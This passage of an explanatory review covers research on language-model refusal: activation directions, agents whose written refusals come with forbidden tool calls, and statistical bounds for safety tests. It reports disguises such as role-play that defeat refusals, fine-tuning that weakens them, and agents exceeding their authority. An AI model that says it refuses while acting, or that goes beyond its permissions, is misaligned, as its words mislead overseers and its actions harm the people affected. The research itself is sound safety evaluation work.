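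Researchers can change how a model refuses without stopping it from refusing. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests when a model was asked questions about itself that it already refused to answer. The rate of safety vocabulary, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), while adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. When asked for its safety guidelines, it now said that it couldn't provide information that might harm others, though that reason fits the request poorly.

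The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The direction for harmful requests seems to carry more of the vocabulary of refusal.

The eleven-type study found similar variation across more types. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady and added the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand the question. With the direction for unsupported requests, it replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. Gemma's refusals usually gave the type of reason that matched the added direction, but the match was looser in Llama. To check whether the subject of the prompts explained this, the researchers rewrote each set to invite another type of refusal on the same subject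 and computed new directions. In the best case, refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three had a small effect of this kind and two had none.

Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then, late in the network, selects the reason for it. In their experiments, a direction shared by both kinds of refusal made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" and "certainly" less likely. A second direction, which separated the two kinds, contrasted words such as "illegal" and "privacy" with words about what information is available. Activations differed along this second direction mainly in the final layers.

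The model plausibly chooses the wording of a refusal after deciding to refuse, but it can't have decided before it had any grounds. The probes already differed in how well they transferred in early layers, which suggests that information about the kind of refusal is present from the start and only later affects the choice of words. There are therefore many kinds of refusal at the wording stage, though a single disposition could produce them all. How similar two refusals sound doesn't reliably show whether they came from the same decision.

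### Disagreement between model families

Models may also differ in which categories' residuals most strongly cause refusals. Park and colleagues ranked their 11 categories by how strongly each residual made harmless requests seem harmful, and the rankings were nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Rankings by how strongly the residuals caused refusals agreed less, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to close agreement. Still, the pattern makes sense if models learn to recognise harm from similar text in pretraining, while each company teaches refusal differently.

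Models also respond differently to the same kind of intervention. In the eleven-type study, removing the direction for one set of unsafe prompts ended 59.5% of Qwen's refusals, 32.0% of Llama's and 0.4% of Gemma's. A researcher might have concluded that refusal has one main mechanism after studying only Qwen, or many after studying only Gemma.

Reblitz-Richardson found that models differ even in what information the decision to refuse depends on. The experiment on OLMo 3 swapped parts of the activations that represent moral content between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a larger part changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on harm and not on most of the model's other moral knowledge. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for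 Qwen was unclear. If that is right, "harmful" accurately describes what triggers refusal in OLMo but is too narrow for Llama.

All of these studies need access to a model's internals, so they cover open models, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only one described as a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before it replies. Its refusals depended on harm, as OLMo's did, but the reasoning it wrote could also lead it to refuse or to comply. Activations at the end of the user's input therefore can't fully determine whether such a model refuses. The process is also more complicated than a single pass from recognising harm to wording a refusal, because the model may recognise further harms, or reasons to help, while it is still writing out its reasoning.

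## Does a model that refuses in words also refuse to act?

A chat assistant can only refuse a request by what it writes. Many companies now also build agents, which are models connected to software that looks up records, sends messages or moves money. An agent can refuse in words, by not acting, or both, so a test of what it writes doesn't establish what it will do.

### How a model acts

A tool is a function that other software runs when a model calls it. The developer gives the model a list of tools that describes each one and its inputs. The model can then reply in ordinary text or write a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs. Suppose a property manager's AI assistant has a tool for opening electronic locks. To open flat 3B, it writes a line such as `unlock_door(flat="3B")`. The software reads the line, opens the lock and returns the result to the model, which then continues.

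The model produces text and tool calls the same way, by predicting what comes next, and one reply can contain both. Usually nothing checks that they agree. If someone asks to get into a neighbour's flat, the assistant could write "I can't help you enter someone else's home" and still include a tool call that opens the door.

Conversely, an agent can avoid doing harm without refusing, because it gets confused, fails at the task or hands the customer to a human. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with customers, includes a check of 100 runs in which the agent took no forbidden action, and reports an explicit refusal in only 58 of them.

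Some tests of agents measure refusal by what the agent says. AgentHarm, a widely used set of harmful tasks for agents, scores refusal separately from how much of the task the agent completes. Under the judge's instructions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the judge reads the text of the agent's messages and counts a run as refused if any message is a refusal. An agent that carried out a harmful task and then apologised could therefore count as having refused.

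### Written refusals with forbidden calls

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields such as medicine and law. The tools were simulated and returned made-up data, and an attempted call counted as a failure even if other software blocked it. Most of the requests used known techniques for getting past refusals, so the measured rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

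All six models sometimes refused a request in words while also making a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. When the prompt required the models to check that each action was authorised, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. There were still 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs with that prompt.

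Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that the model wrote after its last tool call. A model could have looked up a patient's records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira find this hard to believe in 167 of the 219 cases, because the model made a single forbidden call and stopped, but a model that changed its mind after one look-up would have done the same. They also argue that the look-up is itself the violation, which is fair for real patient records, though handing the records over would be worse.

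Comparing the models is also hard. With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, and in runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This may be unfair to Claude, because a model that refuses to act also makes no calls. To distinguish refusal from a general tendency to avoid tools, testers need to know how often a model uses tools when the request is harmless.

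Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and actions by partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes blacked out personal data in its reply while sending the same data in full to a tool. They also argue that safety instructions affect a model's text more readily than its actions. Their own results count against this second claim, since those instructions raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and every other model improved too.

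### The same request with and without tools

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, reported that two models refused about 90% of harmful requests in chat but under 20% of harmful agent tasks. The two sets contained different requests, so the agent tasks may simply have been harder to recognise as harmful.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead compared matched requests with and without tools. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and include 384 harmful requests, each in three versions: ordinary chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's overall rates of unsafe calls.

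| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Same, under pressure | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what it does with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen then made unsafe tool calls on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused as Llama did. Command R's rate of such calls was low partly because it uses tools less often in general. It called one for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

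Within each model, however, the two kinds of refusal are correlated. In all five, requests the model refused in chat were 4 to 25 percentage points less likely to lead to an unsafe call than those it didn't refuse. The system prompts may explain some of this link, because a third of the requests came with safety instructions, which probably increased refusals in chat as well as reducing unsafe calls.

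The requests in the versions with tools also mentioned the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by keeping AgentHarm's requests unchanged and varying only the instructions and tools around them. The table gives refusal rates for four of the paper's eight open models.

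| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools shown, told to reply in words | Tools shown, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Agent instructions alone made little consistent difference. Showing the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for a written reply. Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points between ordinary chat and an instruction to act. With tools present, a run counted as compliance only if the model called a function that the harmful task needed. A model that failed to produce a proper call therefore counted as refusing, so the real drop may be larger.

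### What changes inside the model

Giving a model tools might make it less able to recognise harmful requests, or less inclined to refuse the ones it recognises. Rodríguez and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Information about harm was still easy to read from the model's activations when tools were present, but a request had to score higher on harm before the model refused it. Translation into a low-resource language, by contrast, lowered the harm scores.

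The difference seems to go beyond a higher threshold. In the seven models they tested for this, Rodríguez and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. Switching off a setting's own neurons weakened its signal more than switching off the other setting's neurons did, so the two settings rely on partly different neurons.

Gupta and colleagues measured activation in five models along a refusal direction computed from chat prompts. Activation fell when tools were present in every model except Llama. In all five, lower activation was associated with unsafe tool calls. A randomly chosen unsafe case had a 76% to 86% chance of having lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one.

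They then reset this activation to its value for the matching chat request. If tools had only weakened the refusal signal, this should have reversed most of the unsafe calls. It reversed 13% in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R, but 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the reversed cases, the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call, and at least 80% of the calls that remained were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on which actions it treats as acceptable.

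This is only modest evidence against a suppressed signal, because the direction didn't control refusal well even in chat. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful requests more often. In Llama the signal hadn't fallen, so there was little to restore.

### Does written refusal control the call?

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied a model's decision to call a tool that fetches a web page. It used 296 harmful requests, each containing the address of a relevant page, and paired each with a harmless request to summarize the same page.

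| Model | Page fetched, harmful request | Page fetched, harmless request | Harmful answer after fetching for a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 94.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 93.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 98.6% | 43.8% |

These closed models readily used the tool for harmless requests, so a general tendency to avoid it can't explain why they held back on harmful ones. The harmfulness of a request does affect whether they act, but far from reliably.

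In seven smaller open models, 33.6% of the calls to fetch a page for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The model hadn't yet seen the page, so it can't have refused because of the contents, though that might explain the cases in the study by Cartagena and Teixeira. However, fetching a page can't by itself damage anything, and the results might differ for a tool that sends money.

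A model can also give a harmful answer without calling a tool, so counting only tool calls can make it look safer than it is. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it gave harmful answers to another 59.5% using information from its training.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each open model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved tools. The rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three still fetched the page for about 95% or more of harmless requests. So training these models to refuse in words also changed what they did.

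The other four models did not give such a clean result. One fetched pages noticeably less often for harmless requests, two stopped fetching them, and one got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls. Each model had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the training recipe.

Training with tools present can also have large effects. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to refuse harmful agent tasks and carry out harmless ones. Their refusal rates on AgentHarm rose from 0–53% to 79.5–88.6%, though the trained models also refused up to 12.5% of harmless tasks. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) taught agents to plan, check the plan for safety and then choose explicitly between acting and refusing, which also increased refusal of harmful tasks. But in *Unintended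 Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that training on ordinary agent tasks made models less likely to refuse harmful ones.

### Recognising a risk and holding back

An agent might also recognise that an action is dangerous and still take it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four safety benchmarks for agents, two of which are relevant here. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents at work and judges whether their actions were safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model itself completes.

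Across 18 models, the rank correlation between clearing harmless records and holding back from harmful tasks was only +0.02. The first seven models alone had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64, but a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Clearing harmless records is only half of recognising risk. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, also had little correlation with holding back (about −0.10, calculated from the scores in the paper's table). With so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

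AgentHarm scores were much more closely related to scores on a chat test. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that models that completed less of the harmful tasks also gave less help with harmful requests in chat, where the prompts were designed to defeat refusal. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This suggests that refusing in words and refusing to act vary together across models, although a careful company probably trains its models to do both.

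A failed attempt also counts as safe in AgentHarm's completion score. Llama 3.1 8B got the best score of the 18 models, yet it refused only 9.6% of harmful tasks when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to act. The two set-ups differ, but the model probably fails at these tasks more often than it refuses them.

### A second disposition, a second track or a mask?

On the standard view, declining in text and not making a tool call are two dispositions by definition, because their manifestations differ. Vetter's account distinguishes dispositions by manifestation alone, and the number depends on how the manifestation is described. Both behaviors count as "withholding help with harm", but only declining in text counts as "writing a refusal". We can't tell from either view whether a test of one behavior predicts the other.

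*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that there is a more fundamental difference between text and actions. In its view, harmful text is harmful whoever asks for it, but whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user had the authority to order, which the model can't see. The paper concludes that training can't make a model's actions safe, and that other software should check each tool call against the user's permissions. This is a good argument for such checks, but it doesn't show that training is useless. Many of AgentHarm's tasks would be harmful no matter who authorized them, and a system prompt can tell the model what a user is allowed to do.

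Li and Zhao argue more convincingly that a refusal rate doesn't show whether an agent stays within its authority. If a task requires one folder, an agent that opens only that folder and an agent that opens the whole account have both complied, but the second has exceeded its authority.

Part of the evidence fits the idea that tools mask a disposition to refuse, meaning that they stop it from showing. The model refuses again when researchers take the tools away, and it represents the harm with or without them. But when a model writes a refusal while making the tool call, the disposition does show in its words, so the mask would have to block only the action.

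Refusing in words and refusing to act are also unlikely to be entirely separate dispositions, at least in the three models where training on written refusals reduced harmful calls without much effect on harmless ones. They are better described as two parts of one disposition, provided that the link between them can be strong in one model and weak in another. Training a model to withhold harmful calls without writing refusals would test the link in the other direction. If the model then declined more harmful requests in ordinary chat, the two parts would have to share more than the habit of writing an apology.

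## How far does a passed test generalise?

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful requests about weapons, 100 about fraud and 100 about harassment, and the model refuses all 300. How far the developer can generalise from this result to other harmful requests depends on whether the ones the model would answer are spread evenly over all kinds of request or concentrated in a few.

If they are spread evenly, the model has a single failure rate, p. The chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

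bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a test of 300 requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a model that failed more often would pass less than one time in 20.

If each class of request has its own failure rate, unrelated to the others, the same result bounds the rate at about 3% for each of the three tested classes. It is no evidence about a fourth class, such as privacy requests, because a model that answered all of those would have been just as likely to pass.

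Even on the favourable assumption of a single failure rate, ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a test with no failures must include 299 prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has only 2,100.

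### When prompts resemble one another

Most real cases lie between these two. Score each prompt 1 if the model fails and 0 if it refuses, so that each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two prompts in the same class. The total score for a class of m prompts then has the variance

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

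If the prompts were unrelated, the variance would be m × p(1 − p), so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally informative. The results for three classes of 100 prompts with no failures are as follows.

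| Correlation within a class (r) | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 14 | 19% |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 63% |

When r is 0.2, adding prompts to the same three classes barely increases the effective sample, which can't exceed the number of classes divided by r, here 15. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes the same limit for a single group of correlated judgements. If the developer instead spread the 300 prompts over 30 classes of ten, the effective sample would be 107 and the bound would be 2.8%.

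The 19% bound is approximate because the design effect describes variances. Kaur warns against treating an effective sample as a real one and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rates of different classes follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution. With r = 0.2, that model gives a bound of about 7%. If there are instead only two kinds of class, one in which the AI model always refuses and one in which it fails about 40% of the time, the correlation can still be 0.2, but the bound is about 26%. Since r alone doesn't determine the bound, testers who publish one should explain what they assumed about the classes.

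Several replies to the same prompt are correlated too. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful reply. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so nobody can calculate how often a user would get a harmful reply. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name when they answer questions, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

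The effective sample size also depends on what the tester wants to know. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Similarly, 300 refusals may be plenty to support a claim about weapons, fraud and harassment, but very few to support a claim about other kinds of harmful request.

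### A clean test can't measure r

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the scores to estimate the correlation within each cluster. If the scores within each cluster agree perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, every question counts separately. This method fails when the model makes no mistakes, because all the scores are then the same and the clustered standard error is zero whatever the true correlation.

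A clean test can't be used to estimate r, because r is the variance between classes divided by the total variance, and both are zero when the test finds no failures. A model whose rare failures are scattered at random can produce the same results as one that fails completely in an untested class. The value of r therefore has to come from other models or from earlier tests that found failures.

An experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues provides a rough example. Before they weakened Mistral 7B's refusals through training, its scores in seven domains ranged from 22.8% to 100% and averaged 65%. The variance of the seven scores is 0.094, and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.228, so r is about 0.4. At that value, three classes of 100 prompts have an effective sample of about 7, and the approximate bound is 33%.

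This value is probably too high for a test with uniform prompts and scoring, because the seven domains used different test sets. It may also be wrong for a stricter model. Good general training could remove most of the differences between classes, but a model with one neglected class would have a high r even if it almost never failed elsewhere.

Seven classes also give only a rough estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common rule that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters and tend to be too small with fewer. Estimates based on a few models are no more reliable. In the audit of agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, an apparent trade-off among seven models disappeared among 18. The correlations between traits in the HELM audit can't replace r either, because they measure whether models that are strict on one class are also strict on another, while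 r measures how failures cluster within one model.

### Counting classes instead of prompts

A more cautious approach treats each class as a single observation. Suppose a tester draws K classes at random from all the classes of harmful request, tests each one thoroughly, and the model passes them all. The 95% upper bound on the share of classes the model would fail is then 1 − 0.05^(1/K), however many prompts the tester uses within each class. That is 35% for seven classes, 17% for the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's tests, and 5% for 59 classes.

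The result depends on how finely the tester divides the classes. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, found no false positives in 20 components of its test, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Splitting the same components by operating conditions into 54 units lowered the bound to 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its main claim on the 20 components, since parts of one component are not independent draws. Dividing fraud into forged invoices, fake charities and romance scams would artificially lower a refusal test's bound in the same way.

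Developers also redraw their categories. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since earlier cards Anthropic has added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated eating disorders from suicide and self-harm, and merged two categories of child abuse. These may all be improvements, but they change K without changing the model.

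Developers can't pick test classes at random, because nobody has a complete list to draw from. They test the harms they already know about and usually train their models on the same ones, so models probably do better on the tested classes than on the rest. People who want harmful help try different requests until something works, so a single weak class could account for most of the harm.

Kaur also compared the prompts in two standard tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts scored 0.18 with one another on a measure of similarity in wording, but only 0.057 with the real messages. This suggests that both tests draw on a narrow range of requests. It doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks, because most of the real messages were ordinary and harmless.

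The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws a similar distinction, in general terms, between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) and generalised accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluators can estimate both, along with the difficulty of each question. The restriction to similar questions is important because a statistical model of fraud and weapons requests can't by itself establish that privacy requests belong to the same universe.

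### Why a failure and a pass count differently

If a model refuses every harmful request in a test, that can be quite strong evidence that it rarely fails. No number of refusals can prove that it always refuses, and a single answered request would refute that claim, but developers rarely need a claim that strong.

Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. Suppose a tester initially considers them equally likely and then runs 520 prompts. The table, calculated from Kaur's formulas, gives the probability of the higher rate after the test.

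| Higher failure rate | After no failures | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is informative when failures are common, because a worse model would probably have failed several times. If that model's failure rate were 1%, we would expect about five failures, so even a single failure would favour the safer hypothesis. When failures are rare, one failure is much more informative than a clean result, which leaves the probability of each hypothesis almost unchanged.

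A failure still needs interpretation, since chance or a mask may explain it. If it occurs with only one wording, it is weak evidence about the rest of the class, but if it recurs when the request is reworded, it probably isn't isolated. A pass needs interpretation too, because a filter may have blocked the request or the model may not have understood it.

The strength of a pass as evidence also depends on how likely a bad model is to fail. Kaur imagines a team of experts who can get harmful help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they can't get it from a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If they could get it from 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the same result would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A saturated test has a similar weakness, because safe and unsafe models get almost the same result.

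Testers can check how sensitive a test is by running it on a model they know to be unsafe. For refusal, this could be a copy of the model trained to refuse less often in one class of harmful requests. If the test doesn't detect the weakened copy, the original model's pass in that class is very weak evidence that it refuses such requests. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

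An expert who tries 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt to break the model. Counting those messages as 100 independent trials would make the result look much stronger than it is.

### Crossing the classes

A better design varies several features of a request at once. For example, a tester could write 20 basic requests in each of seven harm categories, then write each one in three surface forms, with each of three intent cues (none, harmless and harmful). Running every version both in ordinary chat and with tools would give 126 combinations and 2,520 trials. The versions with a harmless intent cue would measure over-refusal.

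If the model never fails in a cell's 20 trials, those trials alone put a 95% upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate there. But the tester can also compare all 840 trials in one surface form with the 840 in another, or check whether stories cause failures only when the model has tools. If a test used fiction only in its burglary requests, the tester couldn't tell whether the subject or the fiction caused a failure.

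Testing the same basic requests in each form makes comparisons between forms more precise. Suppose a model refuses 92 of 100 requests when they are questions and 85 when they are stories. If these were two unrelated sets of requests, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Now suppose the requests are the same, and the model refuses eight only as questions and one only as a story. If form made no difference, each of those nine would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. *Who Gets Named* notes that giving every model the same prompts likewise makes comparisons between models more precise, though it doesn't add independent prompts.

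Some developers already use matched pairs for other properties. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair were for the same thing, but written from opposite political perspectives.

Matched tests can also show how much a result depends on the test itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a related experiment with five models, replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones changed some scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on otherwise identical items. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these changes may not reflect a difference in how safely the models behaved.

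The same study shows why testers should report each cell separately. Gringras ran the models both directly and inside scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, for instance by splitting a task among several copies. With one scaffold that split up tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same items. Averaging the two models' results would have made the scaffold seem to have little effect.

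### How many classes are enough?

Generalisability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, helps testers decide what to add to a test. It divides the variation in scores into parts, such as stable differences between models and differences that appear only in particular classes. For K classes of m prompts, a simple version of its reliability coefficient is

G = M / (M + C/K + E/(K × m))

Here M is the variance between models, C is the variance from models being unusually strong or weak in particular classes, and E is the remaining variance between individual prompts. G is close to 1 if another set of classes would rank the models nearly the same way. Adding prompts to each class reduces only the last term, while adding classes also reduces C/K. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar limit in tests scored by language models, where adding items doesn't shrink one part of the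 error.

Gringras estimated a G of 0.251 for a composite of the four safety benchmarks. If that were correct, and G were low only because the benchmarks disagree about which models are safer, raising it to 0.8 would take about 48 similar benchmarks. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so six models are far too few to establish how reliable the composite is. The four benchmarks also measure different properties, so classes of refusal could easily agree more than these benchmarks do. Gringras reasonably concludes that a company shouldn't use such a composite to decide whether to release a model.

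A small pilot can estimate the different parts of the measurement error before a tester runs the full test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a pilot to choose whether to add items, prompt versions or repeated runs. It also warns that the answer depends on which prompts and judges the pilot included.

### Predicting a class before testing it

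The most direct way to test whether results generalise is to hold out an entire class of requests, predict the model's refusal rate on it, and then measure that rate. If possible, the developer should also leave the class out of training, because otherwise a good result might show only that the training covered it.

In the HELM audit, Stewart and colleagues held out individual responses. This is a much easier test than holding out a whole class, because the formulas were still fitted to other models' responses to nearly every request and to the same model's responses to similar requests. Success on the held-out responses therefore doesn't show that the formulas can predict an untested class.

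We can run a crude version of the harder test on the seven domains in the study by Mushtaq and colleagues. If we predict each of Mistral's original scores from the average of its other six, we miss by 33 points on average. If we use Qwen 2.5 7B's score in the same domain, we miss by only about 8. Qwen's score in a domain was therefore a much better guide to Mistral's score there than Mistral's scores in the other domains were.

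Two small open models are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests a method. A developer can run an unfamiliar class on several older models to estimate its difficulty. The item response formula can then combine that difficulty with a new model's results on other classes to predict how the new model will handle the unfamiliar one. The share of held-out classes predicted correctly would be direct evidence of generalisation, though the sample size is again the number of classes, not prompts.

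### Looking for the boundary

A model that refuses every request in a test may be barely strict enough to pass or far stricter than necessary. Testers can tell which by making the requests harder to refuse until the model refuses only about half the time. In the item response formula with equal discrimination, the information in one reply is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of refusal. A reply to a request the model refuses half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative about its overall tendency to refuse as a reply to one it refuses 99% of the time.

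Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a test of this kind in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They combined 875 harmful requests with 397 disguises that make a request harder to refuse, such as setting it in a role-play, and gave the results to nine open models with 40 attempts each. They kept 293 items that at least one model refused between 20% and 80% of the time. A search program then looked for new items near each model's boundary between refusing and complying, using more disguises when the model refused too often and fewer when it complied too often.

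The search mostly worked. The items it found had an average predicted refusal rate between 47% and 63% for seven of the nine models, but 71% and 83% for the other two. The benefit was clearest with the five new models. Three were stricter than any of the original nine, so the existing items were mostly too easy for them.

One of these, Falcon-H1R-7B, shows how misleading an easy test can be. A quick test put its tendency to refuse at 4.91 on the log-odds scale. The estimate fell to 3.28 when it was based on all the original items and 47 new ones near the model's boundary. On an item with a difficulty of 0, those values correspond to failure rates of 0.7% and 3.6%, so the quick test alone would have understated the failure rate by a factor of about five. Falcon also had the worst over-refusal score of the five new models, which suggests that much of its measured tendency to refuse was general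 reluctance.

A serious limitation of the method is that it describes each model's refusal of harmful requests with a single number. This largely assumes that refusal is one disposition, which a tester may want to check. Running a separate search for each class of request would fix this, but would take more work. The boundary also doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use, because the search is designed to pick unusual requests.

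### Asking the model to predict its refusals

Models can also predict their own refusals, which would be an easy way to survey classes of request that nobody has tested. When Gondil asked four models to do this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, both ahead of GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. But the models answered almost all of the mild and borderline requests, so predicting no refusals at all would probably have been right about three-quarters of the time, which makes these figures less impressive.

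The predictions were least accurate on the requests where testers need them most, those that a model refused in some wordings but not others. Accuracy on these ranged from 56% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted its response to 20.7% of the requests at the second-highest level of harm, usually by predicting a refusal and then answering. A developer who relied on those predictions would have overestimated how often the model refused such requests.

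The models' stated confidence was a good guide to their accuracy only in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama's most confident predictions were correct only 76.3% of the time, below its overall accuracy. Accuracy also varied by topic. GPT-5.2 was right about only 82.2% of hate speech requests, while the two Claude models were almost perfect.

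Gondil reports that hardly any requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign that models are rarely undecided. But most of the rates came from three wordings of each request, so they could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Wang, Yu and Zhang made 40 attempts at each item and found many requests that models refused about half the time.

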